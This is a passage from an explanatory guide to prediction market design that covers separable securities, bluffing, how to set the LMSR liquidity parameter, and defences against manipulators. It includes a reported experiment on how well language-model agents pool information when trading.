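When a question is non-separable, the designer can offer another security alongside it. Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan describe a market on whether a candidate will win the US presidency, with two traders. One lives in Iowa and knows whether the candidate will win the state's caucus. The other is an analyst in Washington who knows whether the Iowa result will match the national one. As in the coin puzzle, the price stays at 0.50. If the designer adds a security on the Iowa caucus, the Iowan moves its price, and the analyst infers the Iowa result from that price and moves the price in the presidential market.

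At b = 100, the extra market can raise the worst-case loss by as much as 69.31, and it pays for a fact that the sponsor may have no interest in. Such extra securities are hard to avoid. Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan proved that if a designer knows nothing about how information is spread among the traders, guaranteeing the right answer can take almost half as many securities as there are outcomes. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 joint outcomes, and for an event that covers half of them, the guarantee takes at least 511 independent securities.

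If the designer does know who might have seen what, a single security is enough when the traders' combined information identifies the outcome. Give each possible signal its own power of ten and let the security pay the sum. With the coins, Alice's heads could be worth 1 and her tails 10, Bob's heads 100 and his tails 1,000. A payoff of 1,001 then means that Alice has heads and Bob has tails. Traders would find such a contract bizarre, and Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan expect real markets to use several natural securities instead. Finding the smallest adequate set of these is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in general. They also require that the sponsor be able to work out the event's probability from the final prices. A security that always pays 1 fails this requirement, because its price will be right but will give no information about the event.

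The security may not need to be separable if traders can prove what they know. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) finds that, under a condition on how verifiable the information is, myopic traders using a market scoring rule reach the correct value of any security. A sponsor could make information more verifiable by letting traders attach laboratory reports to their trades.

### Waiting and bluffing

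A trader who can return to the market may gain by hiding what she knows. Two cases show when hiding it is profitable. In each, Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. The liquidity parameter b is 100, and Bob takes every price at face value. A trader who is certain of the outcome moves the price only as far as 0.99 or 0.01.

The first case is the outbreak market, where Alice has seen rising admissions. She could move the price to 0.80 at once. She could wait for Bob's trade and then move the price to the pooled probability. Or she could bluff by moving the price to 0.20, as if admissions were flat, and correct it after Bob has traded on the false signal.

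The second case is a security that pays if two fair coins both land heads. Its price opens at 0.25. Alice's coin landed tails, so she knows the security will pay nothing. If she trades honestly, she moves the price to 0.01. To bluff, she moves it to 0.50, as if her coin had landed heads. If Bob's coin landed heads, he then pushes the price to 0.99, and Alice sells until it is all the way back down.

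| Alice's plan | Expected profit, outbreak market | Expected profit, both-heads market |
|---|---|---|
| Trade honestly at once | 19.27 | 27.76 |
| Wait for Bob, then trade honestly | 18.55 | 34.16 |
| Bluff, then correct the price | 16.38 | 189.21 |

Trading honestly is the better strategy in the outbreak market because both reports are effects of the same event. Once the price reflects Bob's evidence, the other trader's adds less, so she wants to trade before him. In the coin market, Bob's trade makes her information more valuable. Seeing tails is worth little to her when the price is 0.25 and a great deal when it is 0.99.

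Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, proved general versions of both results for LMSR markets with two outcomes, risk-neutral traders and a fixed trading order. When signals are independent given the outcome, like the reports, the only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly from the start, and the price contains all the information once each trader has had one turn. When signals are unconditionally independent, like the coins, trading honestly from the start is not an equilibrium. There is also no equilibrium that reveals all the information within a finite number of trades, because Bob, if he understands the game, no longer trusts a price of 0.50.

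This doesn't contradict Ostrovsky's theorem, since the both-heads security is separable and Alice does eventually correct the price. But the market may close before she does. If it closes right after Bob's trade, the sponsor is left with a forecast of 0.99 for something that cannot happen. Rahul Sami, one of the researchers, makes the same complaint in The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*, that bluffing puts wrong information into the forecasts the market exists to produce.

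The proposed remedy is to make late trades pay less. Chen and Pennock describe a version of the LMSR in which b shrinks over time, which ensures that the price converges to the fully informed one even with independent signals. In the both-heads example, Alice's bluff becomes unprofitable only if b has fallen below about 30 by her second trade. Such a steep cut also reduces the reward for anyone who receives real news late.

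Chen and Pennock also report a laboratory test by Jain and Sami. Prices reflected traders' information better when the experimenters fixed the order of trading than when traders chose when to trade. With a fixed order, traders manipulated more when their signals were independent than when the signals were independent given the outcome, as the theory predicts. This difference disappeared when traders chose when to trade, as they can in most real markets.

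### Traders who dislike risk or unknown odds

Ostrovsky's traders are risk-neutral, but Iyer, Johari and Moallemi (2014), in *Information Aggregation and Allocative Efficiency in Smooth Markets*, studied risk-averse traders in a market with a security for every outcome. They found that the traders learn everything the group knows, as long as their holdings settle and the prices of a tiny purchase and a tiny sale become equal. Cost-function markets such as the LMSR meet the price condition under mild assumptions. A permanent percentage fee keeps the two prices apart, so their result would not cover a market that charges one.

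However, traders can learn the answer without the price showing it. Suppose Alice and Bob both work out that the probability is 0.857, and each has a risk tolerance of 100. By the formula in the last section, they stop trading when the price reaches 0.768, because neither wants to hold more shares. That price is a probability adjusted for risk. Iyer and colleagues show that a single risk-neutral trader is enough to bring the price to the true pooled probability, provided she is in the market with everyone else.

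Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose odds are unknown rather than merely risky, is a greater obstacle to revealing private information. Suppose a trader can say only that the probability is between 0.40 and 0.60, and judges every trade by the worst case in that range. At a price of 0.50 she neither buys nor sells, so her information stays out of the market. At 0.30 she buys, but only until the price reaches 0.40. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2024) showed in theory and in experiments that such traders can fail to reveal what they know even when the security is separable. They also identified a narrower class, strongly separable securities, that avoids the problem.

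### An experiment with AI agents

The theorem also assumes that traders can work out what other people's trades imply, however long the chain of reasoning. Spyros Galanis, an economist at Durham University, tested this with language models in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. Three agents took turns trading in an LMSR market with b = 100. Each of three facts was equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and every agent knew how the facts determined the payoff. The prompts presented the facts as sales results in different countries and listed how far various trades would move the price, so the agents did not have to calculate this.

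There were four puzzles, all with separable securities:

| Puzzle | Each agent sees | Security pays if | Actual facts | Prices if all three reason perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | one fact | at least two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | one fact | all three are yes | yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.50, 0 |
| Hard | one fact | all three are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 |
| Very hard | two facts | exactly two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

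In the very hard puzzle, the first agent sees that the second and third facts are yes and moves the price to 0.50. If both had been no, it would have moved the price to 0, so everyone now knows that at least one of them is yes. The second agent sees the first and third facts and leaves the price at 0.50. From this unchanged price, the third agent can conclude that the third fact is yes, because otherwise the second agent would have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. The third agent sees that the other two facts are yes as well, so it should move the price to 0.

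Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with twelve teams drawn from eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The median market probability of the right answer was almost 1 in the easy and medium puzzles, 0.73 in the hard one and 0.50 in the very hard one. In April he ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the closing price was within 0.10 of the truth.

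| Puzzle | Four strongest January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The stronger models did better on everything except the very hard puzzle, where they failed in a different way. Across all the January teams, 30.3% of the very hard markets closed within 0.10 of the wrong answer, and 37.6% closed near 0.50. In April, the figures were 10.4% and 66.0%. A sponsor would rather have a price of 0.50 than a confident mistake, but cannot tell whether that price means the market failed or the evidence is balanced. These results are for models from the first months of 2026, and later ones may do better.

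Public comments, longer markets and instructions to plan ahead made no detectable difference to accuracy. The theorem predicts this for fully rational traders, but Galanis concludes from the agents' messages that they were not planning ahead. The agents disclosed more of their signals in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market, even when a market had further rounds to run. The first two agents did not become more open at their own last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how strategic traders behave. The average agent also lost 46 per market, which rational traders would not expect to do.

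### Evidence from human markets

People have similar limits. Galanis cites an experiment by Terri Kneeland that measured how many layers of "she knows that I know" people can reason through. About 93% of subjects acted rationally themselves, but only 44% reasoned correctly at the third layer and 22% at the fourth.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* also reviews the market evidence. Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder found in 1988 that laboratory markets pooled private information in some designs, including one with a security for every outcome, but not in others. Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth (2021) combined 664 experimental markets from five studies and found that prices contained almost all the public information but less than half of the private information that traders held. If the outbreak market moved only half as far in log-odds as the combined reports justify, it would close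 at 0.71 instead of 0.857. The equal-weight logarithmic pool of 0.80 and 0.60 is also 0.71, so the sponsor would have done as well by asking Alice and Bob for their forecasts and averaging them in log-odds.

Laboratory subjects trade briefly for small stakes, and their information comes from the experimenter. Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) looked at field markets that used the LMSR and identified informed traders from their trading patterns alone. These traders were a small minority of participants, but only they earned the profits that an informed trader should earn, and markets that included them gave better forecasts. The study doesn't measure how much private information stayed out of the price, but it suggests that a sponsor should worry less about the number of traders than about whether any of them are informed.

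### Checks before opening a market

A designer can find most of these problems on paper before spending any subsidy.

1. List the people likely to trade and what each might know. Then write down the answer for every combination. If the combinations don't determine the answer, or at least change its probability, no market design will help.
2. Take each person's information separately and ask whether it would move her away from the opening price. If nobody's would, the market is in the position of the two coins.
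3. Run the voting test. For a yes-or-no security, finding the votes is a set of linear inequalities, which a spreadsheet solver can handle for a small group.
4. If the test fails, add securities on the underlying facts, or run one joint market on all the combinations if there are few enough. Include the extra worst-case loss in the budget.
5. Count the steps of inference. If the last trader has to reason about what the second trader concluded from the first trader's inaction, split the question up. Human subjects and the AI agents of early 2026 both struggled at about that depth.
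6. Ask whether the traders hold several clues to one event or separate pieces of a puzzle. Clues reward early honesty. With puzzle pieces, the designer should expect people to wait or bluff, and can limit each person to one trade, reduce b over time, or avoid closing the market just after a large trade.
7. Find out whether part of the answer will become public while the market is open. In a joint market on rain on Monday and Tuesday that prices Monday at 0.50, anyone who looks out of the window on Monday can collect up to 69.31 for the news. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* gives a method for switching the cost function just before such a moment. In many cases it removes the reward for the public fact, while the prices for Tuesday given Monday's weather, the reward for improving them and the worst-case loss all stay as they were.
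8. Hold a rehearsal with invented signals and a known answer, as Galanis did, using the people who will trade in the real market. If they close at 0.50 when their combined signals settle the question, the sponsor has learned this with play money.

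## Choosing the liquidity parameter

Once a security passes these checks, the sponsor has to choose b. The budget sets an upper limit, but a sponsor who can afford b = 721 may get a better forecast with b = 100. *A Practical Liquidity-Sensitive Automated Market Maker* (Othman, Sandholm and colleagues, 2010) calls the choice "more art than science". Prices swing wildly after every trade if liquidity is too low, and barely move even after large bets if it is too high.

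### Three sources of error

Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, show what b does to accuracy by comparing the true probability with three prices:

- p_clear, the market-clearing price, is the one traders would reach if they traded only with one another. For Alice and Bob, with a risk tolerance of 100 each, it is 0.710.
- p_eq, the equilibrium price, is the one at which nobody wants to trade any further with the market maker. At b = 100 and an opening price of 0.50, it is 0.645.
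- p_t is the current price, after t trades.

The total error is then

p_true − p_t = (p_true − p_clear) + (p_clear − p_eq) + (p_eq − p_t).

The first bracket is the sampling error, which arises because a limited number of traders each have a noisy estimate of the truth. It does not depend on b. If the estimates are independent and centred on the truth, quadrupling the number of traders roughly halves it. The second bracket is the market-maker bias, which arises because the opening price counts as an extra opinion with weight b. The third is the convergence error, which remains if the market closes before the price has settled.

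Suppose the true chance of an outbreak is 0.75 and the liquidity parameter b is 10. Alice and Bob take turns trading, starting with Alice, and the market closes at a price of 0.664 after ten trades. The closing price is 0.086 below the true chance, of which 0.040 is sampling error, 0.009 is bias and 0.037 is convergence error.

A better opening price reduces the bias without changing b. If the agency opened the market at 0.70 instead of 0.50, the bias at b = 100 would fall from 0.065 to 0.003, but the worst-case loss would rise from 69.31 to 120.40.

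### How b changes the errors

Dudík and colleagues proved that the bias grows in proportion to b when b is small. For Alice and Bob, each unit of b adds about 0.0009 to the bias. At that rate, the bias would be 0.009 at b = 10, which matches the actual value, and 0.092 at b = 100, where the actual value is 0.065.

The convergence error, by contrast, shrinks as b grows. On average, each trade reduces the squared distance between the current price and the equilibrium price by a fraction roughly proportional to b. If a coin toss decides whether Alice or Bob visits the market next, the expected squared distance, measured in log-odds, falls by 1% per visit at b = 1, by 9% at b = 10 and by 37.5% at b = 100. When b is small, each trader can push the price almost to her own belief with a few shares, so both need many visits to accumulate enough shares to stop trading.

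The bias depends on the ratio of b to the traders' combined risk tolerance. Dudík and colleagues therefore suggest setting b in proportion to that total, which they treat as a measure of the cash traders are willing to spend. If the number of equally cautious traders doubles, the sponsor can double b and keep the same bias.

These results assume that traders have constant absolute risk aversion and never change their beliefs. Learning from the price would not remove the bias if traders remained risk-averse. When Alice and Bob both know that the probability is 0.857, they stop trading at a price of 0.846 with b = 10, 0.768 with b = 100, and 0.574 with b = 1,000.

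Dudík and colleagues checked their formulas by simulating 20 random trading sequences in a market with ten traders and five outcomes, one of which had a true probability of 0.92. Large values of b gave the lowest combined bias and convergence error when the market ran for a short time, and small values did better as the number of trades grew. The bias formula stayed fairly accurate at moderate values of b. Because the simulated traders followed the model's assumptions, the results support the formulas but don't show how real traders behave.

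The same theory compares one LMSR market on several outcomes with a separate yes-or-no market for each. When b is set so that both designs have the same bias, the separate markets need between half and twice as many trades as the joint market to reach the same convergence error, even though only the joint market forces prices to sum to 1. In the example of the ten flu strains, the sponsor's worst-case loss is 230 with the joint market and at least 347 with separate markets opening at 0.50, even after their b is cut to match the bias. The joint market may also forecast better in two cases that the model rules out, when traders' own probabilities are inconsistent and when each trader knows about only some of the outcomes.

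### The trade-off in the outbreak market

The table shows how b affects the outbreak market. The last column adds a careless trader who knows nothing about flu and spends 20 on "no" shares just before the market closes.

| b | Equilibrium price | Distance from 0.710 | Worst-case loss | Price after the careless trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.701 | 0.009 | 6.9 | 0.095 |
| 30 | 0.685 | 0.025 | 20.8 | 0.352 |
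| 100 | 0.645 | 0.065 | 69.3 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.589 | 0.121 | 207.9 | 0.551 |
| 1,000 | 0.537 | 0.173 | 693.1 | 0.527 |

The smallest b is the cheapest and most accurate unless the careless trader takes part. When she does, it is by far the least accurate, because her bet of 20 takes the price from 0.70 to below 0.10. At b = 1,000 she barely moves the price, but neither do Alice and Bob. Of the five values, b = 300 leaves the final price closest to 0.710 when she trades.

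Alice and Bob could correct the price if they came back before the close, but ordinary trading also keeps a price moving when b is small. Brahma and colleagues calculated the gap between the prices that result from buying and from selling the same number of shares, starting from the same price. For trades of 20 shares at a starting price of 0.50, the gap is 0.76 if b is 10, 0.10 if b is 100 and 0.01 if b is 1,000. At other starting prices, buying and selling move the price by different amounts. At 0.80 with b = 100, buying 20 shares raises the price by 0.030 and selling 20 lowers it by 0.034.

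### Liquidity that grows with trading

In an LMSR market, a purchase made at a given price moves that price as much after a million trades as after one. Li and Vaughan, in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers* (2013), give the example of a market on a US presidential election. A trader who buys the Democratic security pays the same price whether earlier traders hold 100 Democratic shares and no Republican shares, or 10,100 Democratic shares and 10,000 Republican shares.

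Othman and colleagues replaced the fixed b with one that grows as people buy:

b(q) = α × (sum of q_i),

where α is a small positive constant. Let α be 0.05 in a yes-or-no market. If traders hold 100 shares of each outcome, b is 10, and buying ten more "yes" shares raises the "yes" price from 0.535 to 0.751. If they hold 1,000 of each, b is 100, and the same purchase raises the price only to 0.559. The sponsor chooses the opening share counts, and the worst-case loss shrinks towards zero as those counts do. If the market ends with enough money on both sides, the market maker makes a profit whatever happens.

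However, the prices in this market no longer sum to 1. The "yes" and "no" prices above were both 0.535 before the purchase, for a total of 1.069. With n outcomes, the total can reach 1 + αn ln(n). Othman and colleagues proved that no pricing rule can be path-independent, have prices that always sum to 1 and also adapt to the volume of trading. If prices always sum to 1, a bundle of one share of each outcome always costs 1. With a cost function, buying such bundles then leaves every price and every later price response unchanged, so the rule cannot adapt to volume.

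This market maker must not let traders sell shares, because anyone could sell one share of each outcome for more than 1 in total and make a certain profit. Traders can buy shares of the other outcomes instead, but on worse terms than a sale at the quoted price.

Li and Vaughan proved that every market maker of this type gives up expressiveness. With both prices at 0.535, a trader who believes the probability is anywhere between 0.465 and 0.535 has no reason to trade, so the sponsor learns only that the probability lies somewhere in that range. Widening the range increases the potential profit but loses more information. Li and Vaughan found that the market maker also needs plenty of trading and disagreement among traders to make a profit.

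Liquidity that only grows can also make the price slow to respond to news. *A Bayesian Market Maker* (Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2012) simulated markets in which the true value jumped after a period of trading. The ordinary LMSR price adjusted quickly, while the price under Othman and colleagues' rule took much longer. *A General Volume-Parameterized Market Making Framework* (Abernethy, Frongillo and colleagues, 2014) developed a broader family of markets that set prices from the maker's current liabilities and total trading volume.

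### Market makers that learn from trades

Brahma and colleagues designed a Bayesian market maker as an alternative to the LMSR. It treats each trade as evidence about the security's value and tracks how uncertain its estimate is. It sets its selling price to the security's expected value given that somebody wants to buy at that price. A purchase raises the estimate, a sale lowers it, and a trader who asks for a quote and then declines also provides information.

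The uncertainty estimate of a market maker of this kind can become too small, so that prices respond too slowly to news. To prevent this, the algorithm calculates how likely the last few trades were under its current uncertainty and under twice that uncertainty. If the trades were more likely under the doubled value, as they usually are after a run of purchases, the algorithm adopts that value and prices move faster.

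In six experiments with between 9 and 17 human traders, the LMSR lost money every time. The Bayesian market maker made a profit in five, and its prices were usually closer to the true value. About 30,000 of the 47,232 it earned in its best session came from one trader's unusual willingness to buy at the maximum price of 100. It lost 10,589 in its worst session.

In simulations with automated traders, the Bayesian market maker lost 689,536 in one run, whereas the LMSR, with b = 150 and shares that paid 100, could never lose more than 10,397. The Bayesian market maker may suit an operator who runs many markets and can absorb an occasional large loss.

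### Adjusting liquidity with online learning

*Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (May 2026) proposes a market maker whose liquidity can rise and fall while its possible loss stays limited. The design combines several cost functions, such as LMSRs with b = 50 and b = 200, into one market whose price is a weighted average of theirs. After each trade, an algorithm adjusts the weights based on how much the trade moved the price and how much the market maker could now lose. Small trades in both directions shift weight toward the more liquid cost function, while a long run of trades in one direction shifts it toward the less liquid one.

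Changing the weights changes the cost function, which could let a trader buy shares and sell them back for a guaranteed profit. To prevent this, the market maker charges a fee equal to the largest drop in the cost function that the change could cause at any combination of share counts. The maker's loss for the two LMSRs above is at most 200 ln 2 ≈ 138.63, plus a small amount for combining them.

The fee can make very small trades unprofitable, which prevents some minor price corrections. The paper proves that the market performs nearly as well over time as the best sequence of liquidity levels chosen in hindsight, if the number of switches is limited and the formulas are different enough. Performance here means how well the market balances price movement against the maker's exposure. The proof does not cover forecast accuracy. The only tests are simulations of a two-outcome market with invented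 trading patterns. A run of purchases in one direction may come from traders who have just heard some news or from one careless trader, and lowering liquidity makes the price respond faster in both cases.

### Spreading the loss over prices and time

The pricing formulas of Moallemi and colleagues (July 2026), which make the maker lose the same share of the pool's value at every price, start from the loss it suffers when news changes the probability and somebody trades at the old price. This loss grows with how much news moves the price and with how sharply the value of the maker's holdings curves as the price changes. To keep that share constant, the formula must satisfy

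G(p)² × V″(p) = −k × V(p),

where V(p) is the pool's value at price p, V″ is its curvature, G(p) is how strongly news moves the price at p, and k is a constant. Where news moves the price a lot, the curve must bend less relative to its height.

If each piece of evidence shifts the log-odds by a similar amount at any price, the solution is the formula that Uniswap uses. If the event depends on which of two sides finishes ahead on a running score, the solution is different, and using Uniswap's formula would make the loss, as a share of the pool's value, grow without limit as the price approaches 0 or 1.

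Once the formula fits, the sponsor can control when it loses money by changing liquidity on a schedule. To lose money at a constant rate in the running-score case, it must reduce liquidity in proportion to the square root of the time remaining, so that half is left when a quarter of the time remains and a tenth when 1% remains. Under another schedule, the sponsor takes two-thirds of the expected loss in the first half of the market's life, which might suit an agency that must settle its staffing well before the outcome is known.

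The method assumes that prices move continuously, but a single announcement of a flu outbreak could make the price jump. Withdrawing liquidity near the end also makes the closing price easy to move, which is a problem if the sponsor will use that price.

*The Market Is the Reward* (November 2026) proposes spreading a fixed subsidy over a contract's life according to when evidence arrives, while keeping the LMSR's loss limit. In simulations of 40 artificial worlds, perfect liquidity raised the market's overall score by 0.37 when it was the first improvement added and by nothing when it was the last. Better information raised the score by 0.09 when added first and 0.33 when added last. This suggests that good information adds little to the score until people can trade on it cheaply.

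### A procedure for setting b

An ordinary LMSR with a constant b is the safest choice for a few questions and a fixed budget, because its loss limit is simple and its price is easy to read. Suppose the agency has a budget of 500 and expects 20 traders in the outbreak market.

1. Find the most the budget allows. With an opening price of 0.50, b can be at most 721.

2. Estimate how much risk traders will take. Ask each one for the largest X at which she would accept a coin flip that wins X or loses half of X. That figure is roughly her risk tolerance. If it is 100 for everyone, the total is 2,000.

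3. Decide how much the opening price should count. If traders keep returning, its weight is b divided by the sum of b and the total risk tolerance. To keep the weight at or below 10%, b can be at most 2,000/9 = 222.

4. Decide how much a careless trade may move the price. A person who spends m when the price is 0.50 moves it by 0.5 × (1 − exp(−m/b)). If the agency expects careless trades of up to 20 and wants them to move the price by no more than 0.05, b must be at least 190. A value of 200 satisfies both conditions and has a worst-case loss of 138.63. If the two limits conflict, the agency can recruit more traders, cap the size of each trade or find a better opening price.

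5. Estimate the number of trades. If all 20 people visit only once, b = 200 gives the last visitor a third of the weight in the closing log-odds. With b = 700, the last visitor gets 12.5% and the opening price gets 7%, but the worst-case loss rises to 485. People who will trade only once therefore need a larger b than people who return often.

6. Simulate the market in a spreadsheet or a short program. Give the 20 traders plausible beliefs, let them arrive in random order and add a few careless trades. Run several hundred markets for each of five or six values of b, and compare the closing price with the average of the traders' log-odds. Then repeat the exercise with half as many traders, because turnout is easy to overestimate.

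7. Fix b before the market opens. If the agency changed b from 100 to 200 with the price at 0.80, the price would fall to 0.667 without anybody trading. The agency could adjust the share counts to hold the price at 0.80, but its worst-case loss would then be 230.26, well above the 138.63 of a market that had used b = 200 from the start.

8. Check the trading record while the market is open. If ordinary trades move the price by ten points and the next trader usually reverses them, b is too low. The agency can read an average of recent prices instead of the latest one, and use a larger b for the next question. If many people have bought "yes" shares up to the limit of what they will risk and the price is still close to where it opened, b is too high. A price that stays put because nobody is trading is a different problem, and changing b may not solve it. The agency should first ask whether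 anyone it invited knows something the opening price leaves out.

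## Limiting the damage from manipulators and badly informed traders

Some traders will make larger mistakes than the careless trades discussed so far, and a few may want the price to be wrong. A method of combining forecasts is robust if its result stays close to what good information supports even when some participants are mistaken, biased or trying to mislead. An LMSR price depends only on the shares people buy, so a manipulator and a badly informed trader who make the same trade distort the price equally.

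### What it costs to move the price

Suppose good information supports a probability of 0.60 for the outbreak, and the market price is 0.60. A vaccine maker wants the agency to order more doses, so he pushes the price to 0.90. With b = 100, he has to buy 179.18 shares for 138.63. He gains 40.55 if the outbreak comes and loses the whole 138.63 if it does not. On average he makes

0.60 × 40.55 − 0.40 × 138.63 = −31.12.

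Whoever moves the price back to 0.60 takes the other side of this bet and expects to gain 31.12. If nobody does, the agency gains 31.12 on average but has a misleading forecast.

| False price | Money at risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 13.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 | 28.77 | 2.26 |
| 0.80 | 69.31 | 10.46 |
| 0.90 | 138.63 | 31.12 |
| 0.99 | 368.89 | 117.51 |

Moving the price by 30 points costs 58 times as much as moving it by 5 points. The reward for correcting the price grows in the same way. Other traders therefore have a strong reason to undo a large distortion but almost none to undo a small one.

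A manipulator needs less money to make a likely event look doubtful than to make a doubtful one look likely. If good information supports a price of 0.90 and he pushes it down to 0.60, he risks 40.55 and expects to lose 22.63. A trader who restores the price must risk 138.63 to win 40.55.

### When other traders do not push back

The expected profit from correcting a false price protects the forecast only if an informed trader notices the error, has the money to act, and trusts her own judgment over the price. A sudden price change can make her doubt that judgment. Suppose a trader who estimates an event's probability at 0.60 sees the price jump to 0.90, and thinks it equally likely that the buyer knew something that justifies 0.90 or knew nothing. Her estimate rises to 0.75, so she sells only until the price falls to 0.75.

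Caution also leaves part of the distortion in place. Take the traders with constant risk aversion from the section on the closing price, who never change their beliefs and keep returning until nobody wants to trade. If the manipulator never sells his shares, the price settles at

closing log-odds = log-odds without him + his shares / (b + total risk tolerance).

The other traders bet against him, but each stops when her own position becomes too risky. If the price would have settled at 0.60 without the vaccine maker's 179.18 shares, and each trader has a risk tolerance of 100, the results are:

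| Number of other traders | Price just after his purchase | Price after they respond |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.732 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.669 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.620 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.604 |

Even these traders can't correct the price if the manipulator buys a minute before the market closes. The agency can protect itself by closing at a random time or using an average price. To raise a ten-day average from 0.60 to 0.70, the manipulator would have to hold the price at 0.90 for more than three days, and he would pay again each time somebody moved it back.

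### Manipulators with a stake outside the market

An expected loss of 31.12 won't deter a company that could earn thousands from a bigger vaccine order. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011) studied an LMSR market with two traders, one of whom has an outside stake like this. They found that the market can still collect all the traders' information, because the trader with the stake can make a costly trade to prove what she knows.

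Suppose Alice, who has seen the hospital admissions, will earn an extra 120 if Bob believes they are rising. If admissions are flat, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.80 costs her about 83 compared with trading honestly. The bonus makes that worthwhile, so Bob can't trust a price of 0.80, but he can trust 0.88, because a liar would give up more than 120 to reach it. If admissions really are rising, Alice loses only about 2.5 by going to 0.88 instead of 0.80, so convincing Bob is still worthwhile for her.

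This works only because Bob knows about the bonus. Chen and colleagues found that if he is unsure whether Alice has an outside stake, and the stake could be large enough, he can no longer tell from her trade what she saw.

Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, consider a manipulator who doesn't care about money at all and wants the final price to be as high as possible. Their example is a market on how often other researchers will cite a paper, in which the author, who is up for tenure, can trade. The manipulator has no information, trades first, and is followed by one honest trader. What happens next depends on what the honest trader suspects. In the outbreak market, suppose the manipulator pretends to have seen rising admissions, and Bob's laboratory results are high, so that the correct price is 0.60:

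| What Bob believes about the first trader | Closing price |
|---|---|
| Certainly a manipulator | 0.600 |
| 20% chance of a manipulator | 0.778 |
| Certainly honest | 0.857 |

With more than two possible signals, a manipulator under suspicion claims one of the highest few at random, because always claiming the most extreme one would make him easier to spot. Suspicion also harms honest traders. If the first trader had really seen rising admissions, the correct price would be 0.857, but a suspicious Bob would still stop at 0.778.

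Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far each trade can move the price. A trader who moves it by less than the limit has shown all she knows. A manipulator faking an extreme signal usually needs more rounds than the honest traders, so the sponsor can stop the market once everybody else has finished. In their simulations, the price at that point was sometimes much closer to the correct one than the final price was. The rule also slows the price's response to genuine news, and the sponsor has to know that each account belongs to a different person.

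Some manipulators profit by changing the outcome of the event. A project manager can sell shares in "finished on time" and then finish late. With b = 100 and an opening price of 0.50, she would earn 68.31 by pushing the price to 0.01. The simplest protection is to keep people who control the outcome out of the market.

### Budgets as a limit on harm

The sponsor can also limit each trader's budget. Abernethy and colleagues studied traders who start with a fixed budget, carry their winnings and losses from one question to the next, and can never fall below zero. An LMSR trader earns b times the improvement she makes to the price's logarithmic score, so a trader who makes the forecast worse loses money in proportion to the damage. Her starting budget therefore caps the total damage she can do across all questions.

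For example, with a budget of 50 and b = 100, a manipulator can push a correct price of 0.60 no higher than 0.757. If the outbreak doesn't come, the price scores 0.5 worse than without his trade, and he loses his whole budget. If it does come, his trade improves the score, and he gains 23.29.

Meanwhile, well-informed traders gain influence. Suppose the true probability is 0.80, the price is 0.50, and Alice has a budget of 50. She can move the price to 0.697, which increases her budget by 16.54 on average, or about a third. A manipulator with the same budget who spends it pushing the price down has an 80% chance of losing all of it on this one question.

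In their result for informed traders, Abernethy and colleagues calculate a trader's expected profit from her own beliefs, so an overconfident trader also expects her budget to grow. It actually grows on average only if she forms her beliefs well. The limit on harm applies to the total across all questions, so a manipulator can still concentrate the harm on the one he cares about. He could forecast honestly for a year, build up a budget of 300, and then push a price from 0.60 to 0.98 in one trade.

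The limit also assumes that each person has one account. In a play-money market that gives every new account a free starting balance, anyone can increase their budget by opening more accounts. Devanur and colleagues proved that traders with the same belief move an LMSR price as far as one trader with their combined budget, so splitting money across accounts does not reduce its influence.

| Accounts with 50 each | Highest price he can reach from 0.60 |
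|---|---|
| 1 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 0.853 |
| 3 | 0.911 |
| 5 | 0.967 |
| 10 | 0.997 |

A trader can also use extra accounts to fake a track record. If one account buys and another sells the same number of shares, the trader's total doesn't change, but one account ends up richer and looks like it belongs to a successful forecaster. A company can prevent this by tying accounts to staff logins. In a real-money market, splitting 500 between ten accounts has no benefit except getting around a limit on how much each account may trade.

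Large real-money exchanges have loosened limits on how much each trader can bet. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, contrast PredictIt, a political betting site that capped each trader at $3,500 per market, with Kalshi, which announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. They simulated an election market that matches buyers with sellers and added one rich trader with a biased view. This trader distorted the price temporarily. The size and duration of the distortion grew with the trader's share of the money multiplied by the size of the bias, and the distortion was worse when other bettors followed the price or learned slowly.

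Outsiders often can't tell a biased trader from a well-informed one. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader whose $45 million bet on Donald Trump, the eventual winner, temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket in 2024.

### Experiments in which manipulation failed

Early laboratory experiments suggested that markets cope well with manipulation. In a 2006 study by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, traders bought and sold an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the rest knew the second, so together they could work out what it would pay. In some sessions, the experimenters also paid certain traders more if the median trading price was high. The other traders knew which way these manipulators would push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation had no effect.

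In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) added observers to an experimental market who couldn't trade and had to forecast the asset's value from the market. The experimenters gave some traders a target value unrelated to the true one and paid them a bonus that rose with the share of observers who forecast the target. These manipulators tried to distort prices, but the study found no evidence that the observers' forecasts got worse.

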